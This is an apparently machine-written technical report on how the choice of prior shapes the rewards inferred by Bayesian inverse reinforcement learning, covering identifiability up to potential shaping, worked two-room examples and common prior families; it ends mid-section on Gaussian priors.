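# How the choice of prior shapes the rewards and policies inferred by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

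## What does Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infer, and which rewards can behaviour not tell apart?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants, expressed as a reward function, from a record of what it does. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes this function as given and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples of people who need the inverse method: labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, and engineers who watch expert pilots and drivers because nobody can write down a good score for flying or driving. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that Kalman asked in 1964, before the problem had its current name, whether one could recover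 the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching a controller that minimizes it.

Usually many reward functions explain the same behaviour, so Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers a probability distribution over them instead of a single one. It starts with a prior, the distribution held before seeing any behaviour, and updates it on the observations to get a posterior. The prior's influence on the posterior depends on which rewards the observations can distinguish. For the usual models of the demonstrator, this can be determined exactly.

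### Rewards, policies and long-run value

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a and receives the reward R(s,a). The world then moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, for each step of delay, so a reward that arrives three steps from now is multiplied by γ³.

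The central quantity is Q*(s,a), the expected discounted total for an agent that takes action a now and acts as well as possible ever after:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)], where V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) available in state s.

The advantage A(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is zero for the best action and negative for the others.

A toy world with two rooms, one cold and one warm, serves as a running example. The agent can stay or switch rooms, and both actions always succeed. Suppose each step in the warm room gives a reward of 1, each step in the cold room gives 0, and γ = 0.9. Staying in the warm room forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the cold room, switching immediately has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while staying for one step and then switching has a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Staying in the cold room therefore has an advantage of 8.1 − 9 = −0.9. Leaving the warm room has the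 same advantage (9.1 − 10).

### Bayes' rule for rewards

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the inverse problem in Bayesian form. The data D are pairs of states and actions, (s₁,a₁) to (s_k,a_k), and Bayes' rule gives

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

The likelihood P(D | R) needs a model of the demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximize total reward, as opposed to exploring, and that the policy does not change over time. The likelihood of the whole record is then the product of the likelihoods of the single choices. For each choice they use what is now called the Boltzmann likelihood:

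P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,a′)), with the sum over all actions a′ in state s.

The rationality parameter β (α in their notation) measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. In the two-room world with β = 2, the demonstrator is e^1.8 ≈ 6 times as likely to pick the better action as the worse one, so it picks the better action 86 per cent of the time.

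The denominator depends on the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir write it as a constant Z and absorb it into the normalization of the posterior. If Z really were constant, the posterior would shift towards the highest rewards that the prior allows. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises every Q* by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.9. With β = 2 and twenty observations, the numerator then grows by a factor of e⁴⁰, although the demonstrator's choices have not changed. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), write out the sum over actions for each state, so the added constant cancels. The rest of this report uses their version.

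Ramachandran and Amir motivate Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with an example that has four states, s₀ to s₃, and a policy that takes action a₁ everywhere. In s₁ that action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each; every other transition is certain. A high reward at s₁ would explain the policy, since the demonstrator keeps trying to return there, but so would a high reward at s₂ or at s₃. They conclude that the sensible answer is a distribution over rewards.

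Whether behaviour can separate those three explanations depends on the model of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, we will only ever observe a₁. A Boltzmann demonstrator would sometimes take the other action, usually at different rates under the three rewards, so a long enough record could tell them apart. The thesis *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* notes more generally that no algorithm can infer a reward from a policy without a behavioural model linking the two. Equivalence must also be defined relative to such a model. Two rewards are equivalent if they give the observed behaviour the same probability under the stated model of the demonstrator.

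### If the demonstrator never errs

Take first a demonstrator who always acts optimally, and suppose the observer knows the policy π completely. The likelihood of a reward is then 1 if π is optimal for it and 0 if not. (This ignores ties. A demonstrator who broke ties at random would make rewards with tied actions somewhat less likely, but those rewards sit on the boundary of the set described below, and a smooth prior gives a boundary no weight.)

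The set of surviving rewards has a simple shape. A policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation from it pays, that is, when Q^π(s,a) ≤ V^π(s) for every state and action, where the superscript means that the agent follows π afterwards. Once π is fixed, both sides are weighted sums of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the transitions, the discount factor and π. So optimality is a list of linear inequalities in R. Ng and Russell published this condition in 2000, and Choi and Kim restate it in matrix form:

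[I − (I^A − γT)(I − γT^π)⁻¹E^π] R ≤ 0.

Here E^π selects the rewards of the actions that π takes, (I − γT^π)⁻¹ sums those rewards over future steps with discounting, and I^A copies each state's value once per action. Choi and Kim call the set of solutions the reward optimality region. It is a convex cone, which means that adding two solutions, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another solution.

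In the two-room world, with the policy "switch when cold, stay when warm", the list comes down to two inequalities in four unknowns:

R(cold, stay) ≤ 0.1 R(cold, switch) + 0.9 R(warm, stay)

R(warm, switch) ≤ 1.9 R(warm, stay) − 0.9 R(cold, switch)

Setting all four rewards to the same number satisfies both with equality. Choi and Kim note that the region always contains such constant rewards, since an agent that receives the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer one policy over another. The region also contains the reward that gives a fixed bonus for whatever the demonstrator was seen to do and nothing for anything else. An observer learns little from either about what the demonstrator wants, and no amount of optimal behaviour rules either of them out.

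### If the demonstrator errs at a known rate

A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. Perfect behaviour shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. A Boltzmann demonstrator chooses slightly worse actions more often than much worse ones, so the frequencies of its actions measure the size of the advantages.

The argument is short. Suppose two rewards R₁ and R₂ give a Boltzmann demonstrator the same action probabilities in every state, and the observer knows β. The ratio of two probabilities in a state is exp(β[Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,a′)]), so the two rewards must agree on every difference in Q* between actions. Their Q* functions can then differ only by some amount V(s) that is the same for all actions in s. The best values differ by that same V(s). Since R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[V*(s′)], subtraction gives

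R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The steps also run backwards: adding V(s) − γE[V(s′)] to a reward, for any function V of the states, leaves every choice probability alone. This operation is potential shaping. The complete set of rewards that fit the observed Boltzmann policy π is therefore

R(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], with A(s,a) = (1/β)[log π(a|s) − log π(best action|s)],

where V is arbitrary and turns out to be the optimal value function of the resulting reward. The advantage is the identified part. V is the unidentified part.

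Here are three rewards from that set for the two-room demonstrator with β = 2. Under each of them, the demonstrator takes the better action 86 per cent of the time in both rooms.

| V(cold), V(warm) | R(cold, stay) | R(cold, switch) | R(warm, stay) | R(warm, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 10, 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | −9.9 |

The top row is the original reward, which the agent gets for being warm. The middle row penalises every step that ends in the cold. In the bottom row, the agent gets a large reward for leaving the cold room and loses nearly all of it on returning, so it would rather start out cold. These rewards describe quite different preferences, but no record of behaviour in these two rooms is evidence for one over another.

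With n states and k actions, there are nk reward numbers. A policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward, one per state. Cao and colleagues give this count as the intuition behind their main theorem. A grid world with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 reward numbers, and the rewards that fit a given policy form a 100-dimensional family. Adding a constant c to all rewards is the special case in which V equals c/(1 − γ) in every state.

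### What the published theorems cover

The first result on shaping concerned optimal agents. Cao and colleagues report that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities. But shaping is far from the only ambiguity when a perfectly optimal demonstrator acts in a fixed world, as the cone shows.

The converse needs a demonstrator who randomizes. Economists got there early. In their dynamic discrete choice models the agent maximizes reward plus a private random shock to each option, and Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that two payoffs producing the same choice probabilities differ by a potential and nothing else. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for what machine learning calls an entropy-regularized or soft-optimal agent, one who maximizes reward plus λ times the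 randomness (entropy) of its own policy. For any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function V, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with V as its value function:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

With λ = 1/β, this formula looks almost like the Boltzmann formula above, but the two describe different agents. The soft-optimal agent plans for its own future randomness, whereas the Boltzmann demonstrator of Ramachandran and Amir evaluates each action as if it will act optimally afterwards, then errs again at the next step. The identified parts of the two formulas differ by an amount that depends on the state, so the same policy generally implies different sets of rewards under the two models. In both models, however, only V is free, so the directions of ambiguity are the same. This shared ambiguity is what matters for choosing a prior, and it is why theorems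 about soft-optimal agents carry over.

These identifiability results do not carry over to every kind of imperfect agent. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the reward is identified up to potential shaping because of the entropy term. This result may fail with another regularizer or with safety constraints on the demonstrator.

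The theorem of Cao and colleagues assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not cover most robots. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. In this setting, two rewards give a soft-optimal agent the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ by potential shaping plus an arbitrary change on states and actions that the agent encounters with probability zero. The arbitrary change adds to the ambiguity whenever the demonstrator cannot reach part of the state space.

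### Scale, and the trouble with not knowing β

Doubling every reward doesn't change how an optimal demonstrator behaves, but it does change how a Boltzmann demonstrator with a fixed β behaves. If the reward for the warm room is 2 per step instead of 1, the advantages double to −1.8 and the Boltzmann demonstrator's error rate drops from 14 per cent to under 3 per cent. Behaviour therefore identifies the scale of the rewards if the observer knows β.

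Behaviour can identify the scale of the reward only if β is known. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c also multiplies Q* by c, and the likelihood depends only on the product βQ*. A demonstrator with rationality β and reward R therefore behaves exactly like one with rationality β/c and reward cR. For example, a careful person with mild preferences can behave the same way as a careless person with strong ones. If β is unknown, behaviour identifies only the product of β and the scale, so the family of equivalent pairs of β and reward has one more free dimension than the family of equivalent rewards for a known β. In practice, β is often set rather than measured. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a parameter expressing confidence in the expert, and Cao and colleagues assume that λ is given. Choosing the value of β sets the unit of the inferred rewards.

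### More data of the same kind, and data of another kind

More data does not remove this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues separate it from sampling error by splitting the problem into two steps, estimating the policy from observed actions and then inverting the policy into a reward. The first step improves with data. If every state keeps recurring, the share of visits to s on which the demonstrator chose a converges to π(a|s). In the two-room world, twenty visits to the cold room estimate the advantage of staying there with a standard error of about 0.32, and two thousand visits reduce that to about 0.03. The difference between V(cold) and V(warm) is −1 in the top row of the table and 10 in the bottom row, but the two rows have exactly equal likelihood however many visits we observe, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

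Statistical results on learning rates reflect this distinction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features and show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Their error measure gives zero weight to the directions in which the weights can move without changing the agent's behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of the rewards that produce the same behaviour, and proves finite-sample guarantees for recovering it. Neither result removes the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) characterize the ambiguity that remains even with infinite data from several popular sources,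 including comparisons between trajectories, and propose taking it into account when choosing data sources.

Data from a second setting can reduce ambiguity that more data from the first would leave. Cao and colleagues show that watching agents with the same reward under two discount factors, or in two worlds with different transitions, generally identifies the reward up to a constant, provided the settings differ enough for a certain set of linear equations to have only trivial solutions. In the two-room world, any two different discount factors are enough. This works because a single policy reflects a mixture of the immediate reward and the value of where the action leads, and changing γ or the transitions alters the mixture but not the reward. For perfectly optimal demonstrators, the corresponding result, which Cao and colleagues attribute to Amin and Singh, requires suitably chosen environments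 and leaves both the scale and the offset of the reward undetermined. How well the method works with real data depends on how different the settings are, because small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward when the linear equations are close to degenerate.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as the second environment. Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in deterministic worlds, a reward that doesn't change over time can be recoverable up to a constant when the task has a fixed end. Cao and colleagues extend this result to random transitions. Near the end, the demonstrator has few future rewards left to consider, so its choices depend almost entirely on immediate reward. Its earlier choices then show how it values the future. In the two-room world, two steps are enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

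The remaining way to shrink the class is to assume something about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume that it depends only on the state. Shaping then produces another state-only reward only if V(s) − γE[V(s′)] is the same for every action in a state. Kang states that state-only rewards are therefore identified up to a constant if and only if constant functions V are the only ones that meet this condition. The two-room world satisfies Kang's criterion, so of the three rewards in the table only the reward for being warm remains. A world in which the agent alternates between two groups of states whatever it does fails the criterion, because V can take a different constant value on each group. Behaviour in a single environment is often not enough to test whether the reward really is state-only. If the demonstrator in the two rooms is actually penalised for each step that ends in the cold,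 an observer who assumes state-only rewards will infer a reward for warmth instead, and it will fit the behaviour perfectly.

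## Why does the prior alone decide how probability is spread among equivalent rewards?

For two equivalent rewards, the answer takes one line. Write Bayes' rule for R₁ and for R₂ and divide one by the other. P(D) cancels, and so do the likelihoods, because equivalent rewards give the observed behaviour the same probability:

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂).

The odds between equivalent rewards are the same before and after seeing the data, whether D holds ten observations or ten million. For example, one possible prior for the two-room world draws each of the four reward numbers independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of this prior falls as the sum of the squared rewards grows. Among the three rewards in the table, that sum is 2 for the warmth reward, 1.62 for the penalty on ending in the cold, and about 198 for the reward for leaving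 the cold room. The penalty therefore has e^0.19 ≈ 1.2 times the density of the warmth reward, and the third reward has a lower density than either by a factor of more than 10⁴².

### Splitting the posterior into two factors

We can get the whole posterior, and not just the odds between pairs of rewards, by changing coordinates. Each reward determines V and A, and any V together with any A whose largest value in each state is 0 determines exactly one reward, R(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use the same one-to-one correspondence between rewards and optimal Q-values in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A prior on rewards is therefore also a prior on pairs (A, V), which we can write as p(A) p(V | A).

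Now put Q* = A + V into the Boltzmann likelihood. The factor exp(βV(s)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βA(s,a)) / Σ exp(βA(s,a′)).

The likelihood depends on A alone. Multiplying it by the prior and normalizing gives

p(A, V | D) = p(A | D) p(V | A).

The factor p(A | D) is the ordinary Bayesian posterior over advantages, and it narrows as observations accumulate. The factor p(V | A) is the prior's conditional distribution. It does not depend on D, so observations never change it. If every state keeps recurring and the prior does not exclude the true advantages, p(A | D) concentrates on them. The posterior over rewards then approaches p(V | A) at the true A, which is a distribution over one class of equivalent rewards.

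We can also write p(V | A) in terms of the original prior density on rewards, p_R. Changing coordinates usually multiplies a density by a determinant that accounts for stretching. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the determinant for the step from rewards to Q-values as det(I − γP̄), where P̄ holds the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the optimal policy. Splitting Q* into A and V adds no further factor. The determinant changes only when the optimal policy changes, and A already tells us which actions are optimal, so for a given A it is a constant. Hence

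p(V | A) ∝ p_R(A + V − γE[V(s′)]).

To find how probability is spread within a class of equivalent rewards, we take the prior density along the class and rescale it to total one. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. By the argument above, leaving it out can shift probability between classes with different optimal policies but can't change the spread within a class.

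The factorization survives several changes to the setting, although the line between its two factors moves:

- If the observer doesn't know β, the prior's conditional covers β as well as V, so it also determines the scale of the rewards.
- If the demonstrator never visits some states, the advantages in those states join V on the prior's side.
- For the soft-optimal agent of the previous section, λ log π(a|s) takes the place of A and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

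When the demonstrator never errs, the prior determines even more. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the reward optimality region. Once the observer has seen the demonstrator's choice in every state, further observations don't change the posterior, and even the size of the advantages comes from the prior. A similar case arises in econometrics when data restrict a parameter only through inequalities. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that the posterior density in such models falls to zero exponentially fast outside the region the inequalities allow and stays above a positive constant inside it.

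### The Gaussian case in closed form

Suppose that the prior makes every R(s,a) an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². Let M be the matrix that turns V into the shaping term, so that (MV)(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Reading the prior along the class gives

p(V | A) ∝ exp(−‖A + MV‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The exponent is quadratic in V, so V given A is itself Gaussian, with

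mean V̂ = −(MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀA and covariance σ²(MᵀM)⁻¹.

The inverse exists because MV = 0 requires V(s) = γE[V(s′)] in every state, which only V = 0 satisfies when γ < 1. V̂ is the least-squares solution, the V that minimises the sum of squares of A + MV. The posterior is therefore centred on the reward in the class with the smallest norm.

The covariance of the rewards is σ²M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, where M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ projects onto the directions in which shaping can move the reward. The standard deviation stays at σ along those directions however much behavior we observe, and goes to 0 in directions orthogonal to them. With n states and k actions, the total variance starts at nkσ² and ends at nσ². In the grid world with 100 states and 4 actions, a quarter of the prior variance therefore remains.

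For the two-room demonstrator with β = 2 and σ = 1, unlimited data lead to the following posterior.

| Reward | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| R(cold, stay) | −0.47 | 0.50 |
| R(cold, switch) | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| R(warm, stay) | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| R(warm, switch) | −0.02 | 0.87 |

The means form a fourth reward that fits the behaviour exactly as well as the three in the earlier table. Under this reward, the agent gains about half a unit for staying warm and loses as much for staying cold. This compromise between rewarding warmth and penalising cold comes from the prior, not the demonstrations. The prior penalises the square of each reward, so one large reward is less probable than two of half the size. Other priors favour other equivalent rewards.

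V(cold) and V(warm) each still have a standard deviation of about 5, with a correlation of 0.99. They move together because behaviour does not determine the offset of the rewards. Bajgar and colleagues give this as a reason to model the correlations between Q-values explicitly when approximating the posterior.

The width of the prior matters as well as its centre. With unlimited data, observers whose priors have different widths will agree on every advantage, but they will still disagree on how likely it is that the demonstrator would rather start in the warm room, that is, that V(warm) exceeds V(cold). The posterior probability of this is 89 per cent for σ = 0.5, 73 per cent for σ = 1 and 55 per cent for σ = 5.

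### One state, two actions

A smaller example shows the whole posterior at once. It has one state and two actions, with rewards r₁ and r₂, and the future doesn't count (γ = 0). With β = 1, the probability of choosing action 1 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), which depends only on r₁ − r₂. Suppose the demonstrator chooses action 1 in 88 per cent of cases. Then r₁ − r₂ is the logarithm of 0.88/0.12, which is very nearly 2. On a graph of r₂ against r₁, the equivalent rewards form a straight line through (2, 0), (1, −1) and (101, 99).

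Under an independent Gaussian prior, the curves of equal density are circles around the origin. The point of the line nearest to the origin is (1, −1), so the posterior has its centre there. To find the spread, write the rewards in terms of their difference and their average:

r₁ = (r₁ + r₂)/2 + (r₁ − r₂)/2, and r₂ = (r₁ + r₂)/2 − (r₁ − r₂)/2.

Under this prior, the average and the difference are independent, and the average has variance σ²/2. Observations determine the difference but don't affect the average, so the variance of r₂ never falls below σ²/2. The table shows all three quantities for σ = 1 as mean ± standard deviation.

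| Choices observed | r₁ − r₂ | (r₁ + r₂)/2 | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 ± 1.41 | 0 ± 0.71 | 0 ± 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0 ± 0.71 | −1.0 ± 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 ± 0.03 | 0 ± 0.71 | −1.0 ± 0.71 |
| unlimited | 2.0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0.71 | −1.0 ± 0.71 |

Practically everything that choices can reveal about r₂ has arrived after the first hundred.

The centre (1, −1) splits the difference equally between the two rewards because the prior treats the two actions alike. If the prior standard deviation is 2 for r₁ and 1 for r₂, the centre moves to (1.6, −0.4), because the less certain reward moves further from its prior mean. If both prior means are 10 instead of 0, the centre also shifts by 10, to (11, 9). With either change, the demonstrator still chooses action 1 in 88 per cent of cases, because the rewards still differ by 2.

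### Lindley's remark and its price

Statisticians have studied such problems for decades as unidentified or partially identified models. Gustafson (2011) gives a medical example in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*. Researchers want to know how common a condition is, but they don't know their test's error rates exactly. Suppose they are sure only that the test detects at least 90 per cent of true cases and clears at least 90 per cent of healthy people. If 30 per cent of the tests come back positive, the true prevalence could be anything from 22 to 33 per cent. Testing more people makes the 30 per cent more precise, but it doesn't rule out any prevalence between 22 and 33 per cent. This range is called the identified set, and a class of equivalent rewards is an identified set for R.

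Lindley remarked in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". San Martín and González (2010) quote him at the start of their review, *Bayesian identifiability*, alongside Kadane's statement from the mid-1970s that "identification is a property of the likelihood function" and is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. The two remarks are compatible. Lindley is right that a posterior can still be computed, as in the example above, where the posterior for r₂ had a mean and a standard deviation. Kadane's point is that a prior can't make the likelihood tell equivalent rewards apart. In San Martín and González's formal treatment, all learning takes place on the smallest set of parameters that suffices to describe how the data arise. For a Boltzmann demonstrator with known β, those parameters are the advantages.

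Poirier (1998) points out in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that a Bayesian analysis of an unidentified model is always possible with a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, but that for some quantities the marginal prior and posterior are identical. The average (r₁ + r₂)/2 in the table is such a quantity.

Poirier's statement requires the prior to be proper. A flat prior, which may seem neutral because it gives every reward from minus infinity to infinity the same density, does not meet this requirement and fails here. The likelihood is constant along the line r₁ − r₂ = 2, so the product of likelihood and prior is constant along it too, and the line is infinitely long. The total is therefore infinite, and no rescaling turns it into a probability distribution. A flat prior is often harmless in an identified problem, where the likelihood falls off in every direction,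 but here it fails after any number of observations. Very wide proper priors can also cause practical trouble. Lee and Gustafson (2024), in *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models*, report that off-the-shelf sampling algorithms can perform poorly in partially identified models.

*Identifiability of structural characteristics* (San Martín, 2018) still describes the role of identification in Bayesian statistics as debatable, and says that most Bayesian statisticians have followed Lindley. In inverse reinforcement learning, nobody doubts that the posterior exists or that p(V | A) comes from the prior, but people can still disagree about whether researchers who report the posterior should say which parts of it come from the prior and which from the data. The table shows how easily a reader could be misled without this information, since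 r₂ looks like something measured from the data.

### Why an unidentified reward can still seem to respond to data

In the table, r₂ moves from 0 ± 1.00 to −1.0 ± 0.71, although behaviour gives no information about r₂ beyond its difference from r₁. This happens because the prior links r₂ to that difference. If r₁ and r₂ are independent draws around 0, a large positive difference usually comes from an above-average r₁ and a below-average r₂. Under the prior, the correlation between r₂ and r₁ − r₂ is about −0.71. When the observer learns the difference from the demonstrator's choices, they also revise r₂ by the amount this correlation implies.

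*What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models* (Gustafson, 2009) gives the general rule. Gustafson rewrites the model's parameters as (φ, ψ), where φ alone determines the distribution of the data, and calls this a transparent reparameterization. As data accumulate, the posterior for φ concentrates on its true value, and the posterior for ψ converges to the prior conditional distribution of ψ given that value. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, φ is A and ψ is V. Gustafson notes that sensible priors on the original parameters often make φ and ψ strongly dependent, so the limiting distribution of ψ can be very different from its marginal prior, and much narrower. He also warns that some unidentified models have no transparent reparameterization, but inverse reinforcement learning has one, given by the formula for R in terms of A and V.

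Data changes the distribution of V in this way. With one state and γ = 0, V is the larger of the two rewards. For σ = 1, its prior mean is about 0.56, and its posterior mean with unlimited data is 1. The claim that the prior alone governs the spread among equivalent rewards is therefore about V *given* A, and a plot of the posterior for V need not match a plot of the prior.

How much the posterior for r₂ narrows depends on how the prior links the two rewards. Suppose the prior gives r₁ and r₂ equal variances σ² and a correlation ρ. Their average then has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, and so does r₂ once the difference between them is known. Unlimited data therefore remove 5 per cent of the prior variance of r₂ if ρ = 0.9, but 95 per cent if ρ = −0.9, even though the demonstrator made the same choices in both cases. In the second case, r₂ appears to be almost fully known. Comparing the prior and posterior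 for a single reward is therefore a poor test of what we learned from the demonstrations. A better test is to change p(V | A) while keeping p(A) fixed and see which conclusions change. Zheng, D'Amour and Franks use the transparent parameterization for a similar purpose in causal inference, where hidden confounders leave treatment effects partially identified. They warn that results can be highly sensitive to the parameterization and the prior, "often in surprising ways".

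### Credible sets and confidence sets

Uncertainty about an inferred reward is usually expressed as an interval. A Bayesian 95 per cent credible set contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability. A frequentist 95 per cent confidence set comes from a procedure whose sets contain the true value in at least 95 per cent of repeated samples, whatever that value is. The two nearly coincide in regular identified problems with plenty of data, but not when parameters are only partially identified. For such parameters, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) proved in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that, in large samples, credible sets made up of the values with the highest posterior density exclude parts of the estimated identified set, whereas confidence sets extend beyond its boundaries.

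The two-action example shows why, if we also assume that both rewards lie between −3 and 3. When r₁ − r₂ = 2, the identified set for r₂ runs from −3 to 1. After 100 choices, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 1.4 to 2.6. A cautious frequentist will then accept any r₂ from −3 to 3 − 1.4 = 1.6, and the upper end falls towards 1 with more data. With unlimited data, a Bayesian with the Gaussian prior (σ = 1, cut off at the same bounds) has a 95 per cent credible set from about −2.4 to 0.4, strictly inside the identified set. It excludes part of the identified set because it leaves out 5 per cent of the posterior probability and the posterior doesn't shrink to a point. The excluded values in the identified set still fit the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. Without the bounds, the credible set hardly changes, but the identified set for r₂ becomes the whole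 line.

In these problems, a 95 per cent credible set still contains the true parameters in 95 per cent of cases if those parameters are drawn from the investigator's prior. Gustafson stresses that this holds at every sample size, even when the parameters are not identified. For any particular true value, though, coverage tends to either 100 per cent or 0 as data accumulate, because the limiting set either contains that value or doesn't.

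In the two-action example without bounds and with σ = 1, the limiting credible set for r₂ is −(r₁ − r₂)/2 ± 1.39. It misses the true r₂ exactly when the average of the two rewards is more than 1.39 from zero. If the demonstrator's rewards are (2, −2), the set contains the true r₂, even though −2 is rather extreme under the prior. If the rewards are (4, 0), the set runs from −3.4 to −0.6 and excludes the true r₂ of 0, which is the most probable value under the prior. Gustafson found the same pattern when he simulated a randomized trial in which some patients ignore their assignment. In many of the cases where the interval missed the true treatment effect, that effect lay near the middle of its prior. He also proved that the prior probability of a miss is 5 per cent whatever the value of the identified quantities, so a miss is no more likely when the advantage is unusually large.

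By Gustafson's account, he and Liao and Jiang see the posterior's ability to rank values within the identified set as a strength, while Moon and Schorfheide are more cautious. Whether this extra precision is worth having depends largely on where the prior comes from. A company that has measured the preferences of thousands of drivers by other means could use their distribution as the prior for the next driver, and its credible sets would then have roughly their nominal coverage across drivers. A researcher who picked a Gaussian for convenience has no such population to justify the choice. Demonstrations can reveal a bad p(A), since the observed advantages may be very improbable under it, but no demonstration of the same kind can reveal a bad p(V | A).

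## Which rewards do uniform, Gaussian, Laplace, Beta and sparse priors favour?

Ramachandran and Amir proposed several of the standard priors in 2007. When they have no other information, they draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least informative distribution compatible with what one knows. That distribution is uniform if we know only bounds on the rewards, Gaussian if we know only their mean and variance, and Laplace if we know only their average magnitude.

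The two-action example shows how much the posterior depends on the choice of prior. Unlimited observations have established that r₁ − r₂ = 2, so the equivalent rewards are the points (r₂ + 2, r₂). The posterior is the prior density along that line, rescaled to integrate to one. Ramachandran and Amir put their priors on the rewards of states, but the same densities can be applied to the rewards of two actions.

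### Uniform priors, with and without bounds

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax, with density 1/(2Rmax), for an observer who is "completely agnostic". In the earlier example with Rmax = 3, r₂ lies between −3 and 1. Every value in that range is equally probable under this prior, so (3, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −3) have the same prior density.

The bound Rmax, even when set for convenience, has a large effect on how uncertain the observer is about r₂. With Rmax = 1, the only remaining reward is (1, −1), so the observer appears to know both numbers exactly. With Rmax = 10, r₂ can be anything from −10 to 8.

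A uniform prior on rewards still favours some behaviours over others. If two options have independent rewards, each uniform on [−3, 3], the rewards are eleven times as likely to differ by less than 1 as by more than 5. Before seeing any choices, the observer therefore expects a demonstrator who is close to indifferent between the options. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) constructs alternative priors for a given environment, but proves that they can favour some policies over others in another environment that differs only in its discount factor.

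For users who don't want to specify Rmax, Ramachandran and Amir propose the improper prior P(R) = 1 for all R. This flat prior gives no posterior in the previous section's two-action example, because its total along the line is infinite. It also gives none in any infinite-horizon discounted problem, even if rewards depend only on the state, because any constant can be added to the rewards, which makes every class of equivalent rewards unbounded.

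Treating the improper prior as the limit of wider and wider uniform priors doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the bounds grow. With bounds −L and L, the posterior mean of r₂ is −1 for every L above 1. With bounds −L and 3L, it is L − 1, which grows without limit. This problem may go unnoticed in practice, because the sampling algorithm of Ramachandran and Amir uses only the ratio of the densities at two rewards, which exists even when the density integrates to infinity. The sampler will run and return an average, but its samples don't converge to a distribution, so the average depends on where the run started and how long it lasted.

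### Gaussian and Laplace priors

Ramachandran and Amir give one reason for both the Gaussian and the Laplace prior, which is that many real problems have "parsimonious reward structures", with negligible rewards in most states. The Gaussian density is

p(r) = exp(−r²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

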